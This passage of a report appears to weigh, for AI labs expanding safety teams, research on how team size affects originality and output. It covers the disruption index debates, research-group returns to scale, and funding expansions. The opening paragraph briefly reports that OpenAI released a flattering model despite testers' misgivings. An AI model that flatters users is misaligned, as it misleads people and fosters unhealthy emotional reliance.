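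OpenAI's release of a flattering model shows how much these decisions matter. The company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that work part of the pre-launch checks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such problems, even when other test results look good.

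## Do larger teams do less original research?

A safety team could produce more as it grows but become less original, with more people refining known methods and hardly anyone proposing new ones. That would be a serious loss because AI safety is a young field and may not have found its best methods yet. Researchers who study science have looked for this pattern in tens of millions of papers, but they still disagree about whether it exists, largely because originality is hard to measure.

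### From lone scholars to teams

In the second half of the twentieth century, teams replaced individuals as the main producers of research. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents and found this change in nearly every field. In the social sciences, for instance, the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000. Team papers also attracted more citations than papers by individuals, and their lead grew over time. Teams came to produce the most highly cited work in areas where individuals had once done so.

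Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, but not what kind of contribution it makes. A paper that starts a new line of research and one that perfects an old technique can each have a thousand citations.

### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, tried to tell these contributions apart. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, using an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had proposed in 2017. For any paper, the disruption index is:

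D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

- i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper, and 20 of them also cite at least one of its references. Another 140 papers cite any of those references but not the paper itself. Then i is 40, j is 20 and k is 140, so D = (40 − 20)/(40 + 20 + 140) = 0.1.

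The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it drew on, which suggests it has replaced that work. A negative score means they mostly cite the paper together with its sources, which suggests it developed their ideas. Most scores are close to zero because k is usually large. If 1,940 papers in the example had cited only the references, D would have been 0.01.

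Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, report that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, which puts it in the top 1%. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which is in the bottom 6% despite being almost neutral.

### What Wu, Wang and Evans found

Larger teams had lower disruption scores in all three kinds of work. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier draft of the study covering more than 50 million works, reports that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as team size grew from one to 50. The draft's charts use percentile ranks instead of raw scores.

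Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but rarely wrote a highly disruptive one.

Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Other researchers noticed large teams' papers quickly because many of them were already working on the same problems. Small teams' papers gained recognition much later, "if at all", according to the published abstract.

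Researchers choose their collaborators, so small teams might simply attract more original people. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared papers the same author wrote in teams of different sizes, and also adjusted for a hundred variables describing each paper's title and abstract. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained.

This comparison rules out fixed differences between people, but not differences between their projects. The same physicist may work out a strange idea alone, then join 40 colleagues to run an experiment that everyone already agrees is worth doing. The experiment needs a large team, and it probably wouldn't have been more disruptive with a team of four. A hundred variables can capture much of a paper's subject but may miss how risky the idea seemed beforehand.

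### Longer reference lists and missing references

The score also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example above had reported the same discovery but cited twice as many earlier papers. Some of the 40 papers that cited it but none of its references would now probably cite one, and many more papers would cite only the references. If i fell to 30, j rose to 30 and k doubled to 280, D would drop from 0.1 to zero.

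Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argued that longer reference lists explain much of the apparent disadvantage of large teams. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and teams grew over the same decades. The paper on DNA's structure had two authors and six references, while the human genome paper had more than 200 authors and 452 references. A study that doesn't fully adjust for the number of references could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of team size.

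They tested the idea on the journal *PNAS*, which for a time published long articles online under the name PNAS Plus. These were nearly identical to its ordinary articles except that they were longer and had more references, and the comparison supported the claim that longer reference lists lower the score.

Petersen and colleagues also objected to percentile ranks. Most scores are so close together that a tiny change in D can move a paper past a large share of the others. In their own analysis of 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, they used raw scores and adjusted for citations and references. The effect of team size was tiny and turned positive for papers with eight or more authors.

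Missing data can cause a more extreme error. If a database records no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references. They were disputing Park, Leahey and Funk's claim that science has become less disruptive over time. But the same error could make small teams look disruptive, because older papers have fewer authors and more often lack recorded references.

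Park, Leahey and Funk answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remained when they excluded papers without references. They also found that their critics' data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several books by Dr. Seuss, which would not be expected to cite earlier research. *Nature* published the critique and Park and colleagues' reply in 2026. By then the critics claimed in their title only that such errors "can partially drive" the measured decline.

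### Three hundred and twenty ways to run the numbers

Wu's and Petersen's groups used different databases, periods and statistical models, so it was unclear which choice caused the disagreement. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), Leibel and Bornmann ran all the main combinations of these choices on one set of 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. They avoided the problem of missing references by using only papers whose references were all in the database.

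A model like Wu's reproduced the earlier negative effect of team size, and a model like Petersen's reproduced the very small positive one. Of the 320 combinations, 222 gave a significantly negative effect and 38 a significantly positive one.

Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that compared each author's papers with the same author's other papers, adjusted for citation counts and followed citations for at least ten years. The ten-year minimum matters because small teams' work takes longer to gain recognition, and *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) had found that tracking citations over short periods understates the long-term disruption of that work. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 gave a significantly negative effect.

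However, the effect was very small. On average, each extra author lowered the score by about 0.009 standard deviations, so a paper by seven people scored about 0.05 standard deviations below one by two people. The gap between a median author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was 0.3 standard deviations, about six times as large. If these estimates apply to a lab, which researchers it hires matters much more than whether they work in pairs or groups of seven.

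The true effect of team size could be larger than this if some of the adjustments remove part of it. An original paper may have a short reference list because there is little earlier work to cite, so adjusting for the list's length could hide some of the originality the researchers want to measure. For this reason, Leibel and Bornmann ran their models both with and without that adjustment.

### The 2026 dispute

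In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie claimed that the original finding was backwards. They analysed about 47 million papers and found that larger teams cited more references and that D fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items. They then shuffled which papers cited which, while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost unchanged. In the shuffled network, where no paper could really have displaced another, D still fell about 85% as much.

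Next, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those in solo-authored papers. D now rose with team size. But deleting references tends to raise D, and larger teams' papers lost more of them, so the deletions themselves may explain some of the rise. Huang and Xie present the test as a check on the index, not as an estimate of the effect of team size.

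They also proposed a measure called 1D, which is the average of the disruption scores calculated against each reference separately. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

Huang and Xie compared the measures using papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. They calculated how often a randomly chosen breakthrough scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. Chance would give 50%. Across six collections, including papers that won Nobel prizes, 1D gave 94% to 98%. The original index gave between 26% and 79%, so in some collections it usually ranked the breakthrough below the ordinary paper.

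Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, also co-wrote a reply the same month, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). It argued that 1D misclassifies important developing work as disruptive. Its main example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero. Another group had just made the first one, using rubidium atoms. The 1995 paper used sodium and produced a condensate over a hundred times larger, so it extended the earlier discovery without replacing it. The paper's original score is −0.55, which fits this history, but its 1D score is +0.61.

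| Earlier work that the sodium paper cited | Citations of that work | Sodium paper's score against it |
|---|---|---|
| First condensate, made from rubidium | Over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Parallel experiment with lithium | Over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap for atoms | About 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap for atoms | About 150 | +0.96 |

1D counts the rubidium discovery no more heavily than the optical trap, and most papers cite many minor works and only a few major ones. Minor works also push the average up for a mathematical reason. If N later papers cite the main paper, a of them also cite a given reference, and b papers cite only that reference, the score against it is:

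(N − 2a) / (N + b)

This is negative only if a is more than half of N, so a reference with fewer than N/2 citations cannot give a negative score. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400. Even if all 400 papers citing the reference also cited the paper, the score would be (1,000 − 800)/1,000 = 0.2.

The same reasoning suggests that highly cited papers tend to have high 1D scores whatever kind of contribution they make. Nobel papers are highly cited, which could help explain why 1D identifies them so well. Larger teams' papers also get more citations, so 1D could rise with team size partly for that reason.

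Lin, Yang and Wu found that 107 of 511 Nobel papers had negative scores on the original index, but 106 of those had positive scores on 1D. They also found that, among papers with the same number of references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the 5% with the lowest D, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams more often produce strongly developing work. It doesn't establish that they produce disruptive work less often, since a group can have more papers at the bottom of the scale without having fewer at the top.

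The two sides even disagree about whether D falls as reference lists get longer. Huang and Xie's objection to the original index and the objection to 1D in the reply are both strong. Until someone finds a measure both sides accept, Leibel and Bornmann's small negative effect is probably the best available estimate. A loss of originality that small would not justify limiting the size of a safety team.

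### Disruptive work can be worthless, and developing work can win prizes

Even a perfect disruption index would not measure value. About a fifth of the Nobel papers in Lin, Yang and Wu's sample developed earlier work, according to the original index. Prizewinning papers also tend to come from larger teams, with an average of 6.45 authors in Huang and Xie's study, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

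These comparisons mostly miss failed papers, because researchers exclude papers that nobody has cited. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of papers with one author were uncited, compared with 18% of those with five and 14.5% of those with ten or more. If the same shares applied to Wu's data, including uncited papers would shrink solo authors' advantage over teams of five in writing highly disruptive papers from 72% to about 28%. This is only a rough correction, because the databases differ and some uncited solo items may be editorials or obituaries.

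James Evans, one of Wu's co-authors, told UChicago News that funders should behave more like venture capitalists and back many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", because most will fail and a few may matter a great deal. That makes sense for a foundation looking for entirely new approaches to AI safety, but less sense for a team that must protect next month's model, since adapting a proven safeguard to a new model means developing an existing idea.

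### Other measures of novelty

Researchers can also measure originality without waiting for later citations. A common method is to check which journals a paper cites together and count the paper as novel if those journals rarely appear in the same reference list. A paper that applies ideas from ecology to computer security would probably count as novel.

Studies that use such measures don't agree about team size either. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) reviews several of them. A 2013 study found that teams were more likely than solo authors to introduce new combinations into familiar subjects. A 2015 study found that novelty rose with team size up to a point and then fell, and a 2022 study found that collaboration reduced novelty. The 2015 finding fits a result in Wu and colleagues' 2017 draft, where the advantage of broader teams in combining distant fields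 levelled off at eight to ten members and then reversed.

A Chinese analysis of about 20,000 papers, *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers* (2025), found almost the opposite pattern, with novelty highest in the smallest and largest teams. The overall correlation between team size and novelty was −0.023, so team size accounted for about 0.05% of the variation in novelty. With a relationship this weak, it isn't surprising that different samples produce different curves.

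### Who gets to lead

A team's size may matter less than the share of its members who help decide what it does. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used statements of each author's contributions in 89,575 papers to identify leaders. They counted authors as leaders for work such as conceiving, designing or supervising the research, or writing the paper. Others had supporting roles, such as collecting data. The L ratio is the share of authors who lead, so an eight-person team with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.25.

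They then trained a model to estimate this ratio for another 16.4 million papers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true values. Flat teams, which have high L ratios, combined topics in more unusual ways than hierarchical teams and did less work that developed existing ideas. Their papers were cited less in the first ten years but more after 20. Larger teams tended to be more hierarchical, but these differences remained when the researchers compared the same person's work in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size.

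Xu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that flatness causes originality. A project with an uncertain goal may need everyone's ideas, while a well-defined one lets a leader hand out tasks. If flatness helps, a manager could make a team more original without making it smaller by giving junior members a real part in choosing the questions. This would also give them practice in setting a direction.

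Lead authors published less in flat teams than in hierarchical ones, while supporting authors published more. A lab short of senior researchers might therefore be reluctant to use flat teams, especially if it judges a team by what its most experienced members produce this year.

*Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) similarly links shared leadership to more novel work at large research facilities, where small teams are often impractical.

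Teams spread over several cities seem slightly less likely to produce disruptive research. Lin, Frey and Wu compared them with teams working in one city, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap came from other differences between the teams. After adjusting for field, period, team size and individual authors, the drop was only from 20.4% to 19.5%.

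Remote work had a larger effect on people's roles, and this result doesn't depend on the disputed index. When the same scientists moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%. The gap between senior and junior people also mattered more in remote teams. In local teams, two authors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, however different their citation records were. In remote teams, the rate was 33% for authors with similar records and 23% for those with the most unequal ones.

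In a lab with safety staff in several cities, juniors might therefore run experiments for distant seniors but rarely help to plan them. The data end in 2020, so they can't show whether the later spread of video calls has changed this.

### A paper's authors are not a department

All these studies of papers measure team size by the number of authors. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) warns that this isn't necessarily the number of people who worked on the wider project. It is an even poorer guide to the size of the department that employs them. A safety department of 200 can work in 50 teams of four. If it hires 40 more people and forms ten more teams of four, each paper still has four authors, and none of this research predicts that the average paper will become less original. Neel Nanda's 16 scholars, who worked in pairs, would count as eight teams of two or three, depending on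 whether he was listed as an author.

An author list can also overstate or understate how many people contributed to the work. A lab might credit 30 people on a paper that three of them planned and wrote. Another paper might have two authors who relied on tools that 50 engineers built.

The original study may also be weak evidence about AI research. Wu and colleagues found their pattern in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Engineering made up about 1% of Leibel and Bornmann's sample. Open-source software is closer to a lab's work, but 69% of the software projects in Wu's data had the maximum disruption score, so the index did little to distinguish most of them.

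Splitting a large department into small teams may not be enough to keep its research original. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, small teams were just as likely as large ones to develop existing work. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it promised. A team of four inside an AI lab faces similar pressures if it needs a manager's approval for its project and has to justify its computing budget every quarter. Fifty such teams working from one list of company priorities would hardly be the disconnected efforts that Evans recommends. To get those, a lab would have to let some teams choose problems that the rest of the department considers unpromising.

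## Does output per person fall as research groups grow?

A research group resembles a team at an AI lab more closely than a paper's co-authors do, because it stays under one leader for years, while co-authors may never work together again. Most studies of such groups find that larger ones publish more in total but less per person. The studies differ on how much less, and on the cause.

### The leader and the next member

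For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 heads of life-science groups at UK universities. Of these, 398 (about 14%) replied and had spent the past five years at the same university. Their groups averaged 7.3 people, including the leader, and published an average of 22 papers in five years. The largest group had 31 people.

The number of papers grew as group size to the power 0.57. That power is the returns exponent, λ, so a group twice as large published about 48% more. Cook and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the raw numbers:

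papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (number of members besides the leader)

On this line, the leader accounts for about ten papers and each added member for about two, whether they join first or twentieth. Curves in which later members add less did not fit significantly better. Output per person therefore seems to fall because the leader's large contribution is averaged over more people, not because members get in each other's way.

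If each new member adds about 1.9 papers, λ (the next member's contribution divided by the group's average) gets closer to 1 as the group grows. A group of two averages 6.0 papers per member, so λ is 1.9/6.0, or 0.32. A group of seven averages 3.1, which gives 0.62, and a group of 20 averages 2.3, which gives 0.82. When everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, λ instead falls towards zero. A manager who saw only the falling average might stop hiring even though the last hire had added as much as the first.

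The figure of ten papers probably overstates what leaders do. Cook and colleagues found each group's papers by searching for the leader's name, so the count includes projects that other groups ran. Leaders were first or last author, the usual positions for whoever led the work, on only about half of the papers. Counting just those papers gave almost the same exponent, 0.56, so the pattern does not depend on the leaders' minor collaborations. The researchers could not tell whether a leader contributes less once the group is large.

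The effect of growth on output also depends on who joins. Each postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers in five years, and each doctoral student about 1.5. A group that grows by hiring experienced people should therefore have a higher λ than one that hires beginners, at least until the beginners have learned the work.

### Groups that mix fields or span universities

Other research groups seem to become less efficient as they grow. In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues followed 549 research groups and compared their publications and citations before a project began with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions.

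Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that, among the study's groups with several disciplines, those with 13 people published 42% less per researcher than those with five. This figure can be converted into λ.

1. The larger group has 13/5 = 2.6 times as many people.
2. Each person publishes 0.58 times as much, so the whole group publishes 2.6 × 0.58 = 1.51 times as much.
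3. λ is the power that turns 2.6 into 1.51, which is ln(1.51)/ln(2.6) = 0.43.

Doubling a group of this kind would raise its output by about 35%. The increase should be larger for single-discipline groups. In interviews, members of large, mixed groups complained that they didn't know their colleagues well and had trouble communicating. A safety team that puts biologists, security specialists and machine-learning engineers on one project could have the same problems.

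Distance between sites is another obstacle. In Cummings and Kiesler's 2005 study of 62 projects (abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*), projects with lead researchers at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing people together in person helped slightly. The number of disciplines made no difference to outcomes in that study, unlike in the later one, but the sample was small and the researchers reported the outcomes themselves.

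*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better when researchers divided responsibility clearly and shared knowledge with one another. *Funding Team Science* (Cummings, 2018) notes that larger teams held fewer meetings and did less to share knowledge. Some of the loss in large groups may therefore come from too little coordination, which a manager can correct.

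### Small groups inside large institutions

A university can grow by adding groups while each group stays small. Brandt and Schubert (2013), in *Is the university model an organizational necessity?*, tried to separate the effects of group size and university size. They surveyed German research groups in astrophysics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and economics, each usually led by one professor. They measured a group's size by counting its researchers and adjusting for the share of time spent on research. The average group was equivalent to about four people doing research full time. Their main analysis covered 258 groups at 58 universities.

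For publications, λ was 0.55 in nanotechnology, 0.45 in biotechnology, 0.33 in economics and 0.30 in astrophysics, though the astrophysics estimate is based on only about 25 groups. Groups of the same size published more at larger universities. In biotechnology, a group at a university with twice the staff published about 46% more. Brandt and Schubert suggest that large universities offer shared equipment and contact with people who know different things. They conclude that it is efficient to have many small groups within one large university.

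Taken literally, the biotechnology estimate means that a university that doubled its number of groups would publish 2.9 times as much, which is hard to believe. Strong researchers probably prefer large, well-known universities, and this could explain part of the estimate. Brandt and Schubert adjusted for the university's age and publications per employee, but they had almost no data on individual ability.

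A 2017 review, *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, found a similar difference between groups and institutions. Of 12 papers on research teams, three found falling returns, three found rising returns, three found constant returns, two found a peak, and one was unclear. Of 13 papers on universities and institutes, nine found rising returns and three found falling returns. This tally counts weak and strong studies equally, but it doesn't support the idea that large institutions are generally wasteful.

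A study of US institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, found that richer institutions produced less per dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) reproduces the study's abstract. This finding may be compatible with Brandt and Schubert's result, because they held group size fixed, whereas richer institutions can spend more on each group as well as have more groups.

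Shared tools and computing power could bring similar benefits to a safety team. But university groups can publish independently, while safety groups at a lab often have to get their work into the same model.

### Output against funding

Several studies measure a group's size by its budget instead of its headcount. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Quebec from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. The number of papers was proportional to funding raised to the power of 0.25 in health research, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in social sciences. In health research, doubling a researcher's grants would therefore bring only 19% more papers.

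These estimates are fragile. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 unusual cases from the 3,142 researchers in natural sciences and engineering, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.92, which is close to constant returns. The power formula also predicts no papers from a researcher with no grants, although a fifth of the whole sample had none.

Many of the excluded cases were the best-funded researchers. In natural sciences and engineering, the top 20 received 40 times as much money as the rest and published five times as much as the average. Their output may look low for the money because many of them were deans or heads of department, who may have put their names on applications for money that other people used.

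Michael Lauer and colleagues at NIH ran a larger analysis in 2017. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) reports that an additional dollar produced the most citation-weighted output when an investigator received about $400,000 a year. At $200,000 and at $800,000, it produced only 25% to 40% as much. Wahls also cites an estimate that an investigator's first standard grant produces about five papers, while a third grant of the same size adds about one.

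The return on each additional dollar rose until funding reached $400,000, perhaps because a very small group lacks the people it needs. It then fell, but total output was still rising at $800,000. The biologist Bruce Alberts argued in 1985 that every investigator can manage only so much research, and that output suffers beyond that point. His explanation is close to the idea of mentorship capacity.

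### Why comparisons between groups mislead

Good leaders attract money and staff, so larger groups often have better leaders. Suppose the true λ is 0.5, and one leader has a group twice as large as another's and would publish 20% more even if the groups were the same size. The larger group then publishes 1.2 × 2^0.5 = 1.70 times as much. Anyone who compared the two groups without accounting for the difference in ability would estimate λ at 0.76.

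In Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to Lauer's analysis because a curve drawn through many investigators doesn't show how any one of them would do with a different budget. In his example, the best investigator gets over 60% more from an extra dollar than a middling one does, but the curve makes that dollar look 2.4 times as productive for the middling one. Moving money from the best investigator to the middling one would therefore reduce total output. Bergstrom also accused the NIH researchers of misreading a graph with logarithmic scales. A line that flattens on such a graph still shows increasing returns as long as its slope stays above 1.

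Measuring group size and output over different periods can cause the opposite error. Cook and colleagues asked for group size on one day but counted papers from the previous five years. Someone who had joined a month earlier counted as a full member despite having had almost no time to publish. This makes fast-growing groups look less productive than they are and lowers the estimate of λ.

Papers with many authors are also hard to count. Suppose two groups each publish ten papers of their own and another ten together. If each group gets full credit for the joint papers, each has 20, which adds up to 40 even though only 30 papers exist. Splitting the credit gives each group 15. Full credit favors large groups with many outside collaborators, and the papers in Cook's study averaged 9.3 authors. Mongeon and colleagues split each grant equally among the applicants but gave each researcher full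 credit for every article. Someone with a small part in many projects could therefore appear to produce many articles with little funding.

Paper counts also give minor and major results equal weight. In Cook's data, citations per paper grew as group size to the power 0.12. Adding this to the exponent of 0.57 for papers gives about 0.69 for total citations, so a group that doubled in size would attract roughly 61% more citations. In Brandt and Schubert's data, measuring output by citations instead of papers raises λ from 0.45 to 0.64 in biotechnology but lowers it from 0.33 to 0.22 in economics.

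Cummings reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found no randomised trials of team size in science. He also warned that studies of published papers omit every team that failed to publish. The exponents describe how large and small groups differ, but are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a particular group hired more people.

### A moderate decline, with little sign of a peak

The estimates still have something in common: nearly all are below 1 and above zero.

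| Sample | Measure of size | Measure of output | λ | Extra output from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK life-science groups | People | Papers | 0.57 | 48% |
| US groups with several disciplines | People | Published output | 0.43 | 35% |
| German groups in four fields | Research time | Papers | 0.30 to 0.55 | 23% to 46% |
| German groups in four fields | Research time | Citations | 0.22 to 0.69 | 17% to 62% |
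| Quebec researchers, everyone | Grants | Papers | 0.19 to 0.32 | 14% to 25% |
| Quebec researchers, without unusual cases | Grants | Papers | 0.40 to 0.92 | 32% to 90% |

The exponents for grants aren't strictly λ, because money also buys equipment and may pay for people in other groups. The studies that count people are more relevant to hiring. They suggest a λ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 for adding people under the same leader, close to the range for open-source software. In that range, output per person falls substantially as a group grows, but total output keeps growing.

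One German study, Schubert's *Are there Scale Economies in Scientific Production?* (2013), conflicts even with this. It used a method that allows for several kinds of output at once and doesn't assume a fixed exponent. In three fields, returns were increasing over some ranges of group size and at least constant over the rest.

There is little evidence that total output peaks as funding grows. In Quebec, output in natural sciences and engineering began to decline above about 300,000 Canadian dollars in funding a year, but output in health research kept rising. An earlier NIH analysis put the peak at about $750,000 a year, but Cook and colleagues noted that it included no statistical test of the decline. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie found no plateau among Canadian researchers, though those researchers' grants were far smaller than $750,000 a year.

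*Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* (2022) estimated that professors' output peaks in groups of more than six. But only 4% to 10% of the professors, depending on rank, worked in groups of six or more, so the estimate relies on very few cases. None of this research provides much evidence about a leader with 50 people, because academic groups of that size are rare.

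Size also explains little of the difference in output between groups. In Cook's study, it accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers. In Fortin and Currie's, funding accounted for at most 28% of the variation in impact. A lab could better predict a group's output from who leads it than from its size.

### Several small groups for the price of a large one

By Cook's straight line, a group with a leader and 15 members would publish 10.1 + 15 × 1.9 = 38.6 papers in five years. Sixteen people split into four groups, each with a leader and three members, would publish 63.2 in total, but they would include four leaders, who cost more than members.

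| Cost of a member, as a share of a leader's | One group of 16: papers per leader's salary | Four groups of four: papers per leader's salary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 12.2 |

Small groups give better value unless a member costs less than about 19% as much as a leader (1.9/10.1). Few employers pay researchers so unequally, so Cook and colleagues recommended funding more leaders with small groups.

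They added that the new leaders would probably be weaker. If the three extra leaders each contributed five papers instead of ten, the four groups would publish 47.9 papers. If each member cost 50% of a leader's salary, the four groups would produce 4.8 papers per leader's salary, barely more than the large group's 4.5. Weaker leaders may also help their members less, which could erase the remaining advantage. In universities, at least, many people want to lead a group. According to Wahls, about 60,000 applicants failed to win any NIH research project grant over a five-year period. He proposed keeping each investigator's funding between $200,000 and $800,000 a year, which he calculated would pay for about 10,500 more investigators.

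NIH announced a milder limit in May 2017, equivalent to three standard grants per person, and dropped it a month later. It revived the idea in June 2026 in its *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026). UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* says the options are two, three or four grants each, and that NIH expects to support between 1,900 and 5,200 more investigators with the money a cap would free. NIH received nearly 3,300 responses, according to its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). Cobb (2026) reports in *Washington Update* that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, supported a cap of three. Bergstrom's objection applies here too, because the investigators who would gain money from a cap may use it less well than those who would lose it.

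There are also good arguments for concentrating money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes that past performance predicts future performance fairly well, that some projects need very expensive facilities, and that small groups may lack the critical mass for ideas to spread. Germany gave extra money to selected universities. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* (2025) cites studies that found higher productivity but lower scientific impact at these universities, and others that found they became less efficient.

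The effect of group size on output may depend on the type of work. Cummings imagined a funder with $1.5 million choosing between one team of 15 and three teams of five. He expected the large team to publish more if its members could work fairly independently, and the small teams to publish more if the work required constant coordination across disciplines or sites.

A lab that doubles its safety staff by giving each leader twice as many people should expect perhaps 35% to 60% more research. If it instead doubles the number of groups and finds equally good leaders for them, output could nearly double, but those leaders are the hardest people to hire. A lab with few candidates may have to accept the smaller gain for some years while it trains some of its current members to lead.

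## What happened when other sciences were expanded quickly?

A few sciences have gained money or people much faster than usual, and their experience is the nearest available test of a sudden increase in safety staff. Comparing large groups with small ones doesn't show what happens when a group grows quickly.

### When new money goes into pay

If a government doubles its spending on physics but the number of physicists stays the same, much of the new money will go to raising their salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that something similar happens in the United States, because most research and development (R&D) spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists and engineers responds only weakly to higher pay. Using wage data from a national population survey, he found that pay rose significantly with government R&D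 spending, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work.

His data covered the ordinary rises and falls in federal spending from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay rise, which makes it less likely that all engineers' pay was going up for some other reason.

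Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30% to 50% too high. If extra spending seemed to raise the amount of research by 10%, the true increase would be about 7% to 8%.

The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on pay and everyone earns the same, an elasticity of e means that doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1 + e)). The rest of the money goes into higher pay.

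| Elasticity of supply (e) | Extra researchers from doubling the budget | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

This loss comes on top of any fall in output per person. With an elasticity of 1 and a returns exponent, λ, of 0.6, doubling the budget would raise output by only 23%. Someone who compared output with spending would estimate λ at 0.3 and might wrongly blame the size of the team.

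The elasticity of the supply of researchers depends on how much time people have to respond. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, notes that the supply is unlikely to be completely fixed, especially when a country admits immigrants, but that it can be hard to expand in the short run. He favours training more researchers, which increases the amount of research and makes it cheaper.

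A single lab can avoid much of this problem by hiring from its competitors, but that doesn't help the field and may hurt it. Goolsbee found that government spending raised the cost of research for companies that received none of the money. A lab that raised its pay offers could similarly make safety researchers too expensive for universities and nonprofits.

Safety teams also have an advantage over American physics as a whole, because they are a small part of a much larger workforce. Many of the labs' other employees work in sales or other unrelated jobs, but moving even a small share of the engineers would enlarge safety teams a great deal. The supply of engineers for implementation work is therefore probably quite elastic, while the supply of senior alignment researchers is much less so. Higher pay for senior researchers may still help by keeping some of them from leaving for capabilities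 work.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Freeman and Van Reenen studied the results in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). NIH's annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, it rose 76%, or about 12% a year.

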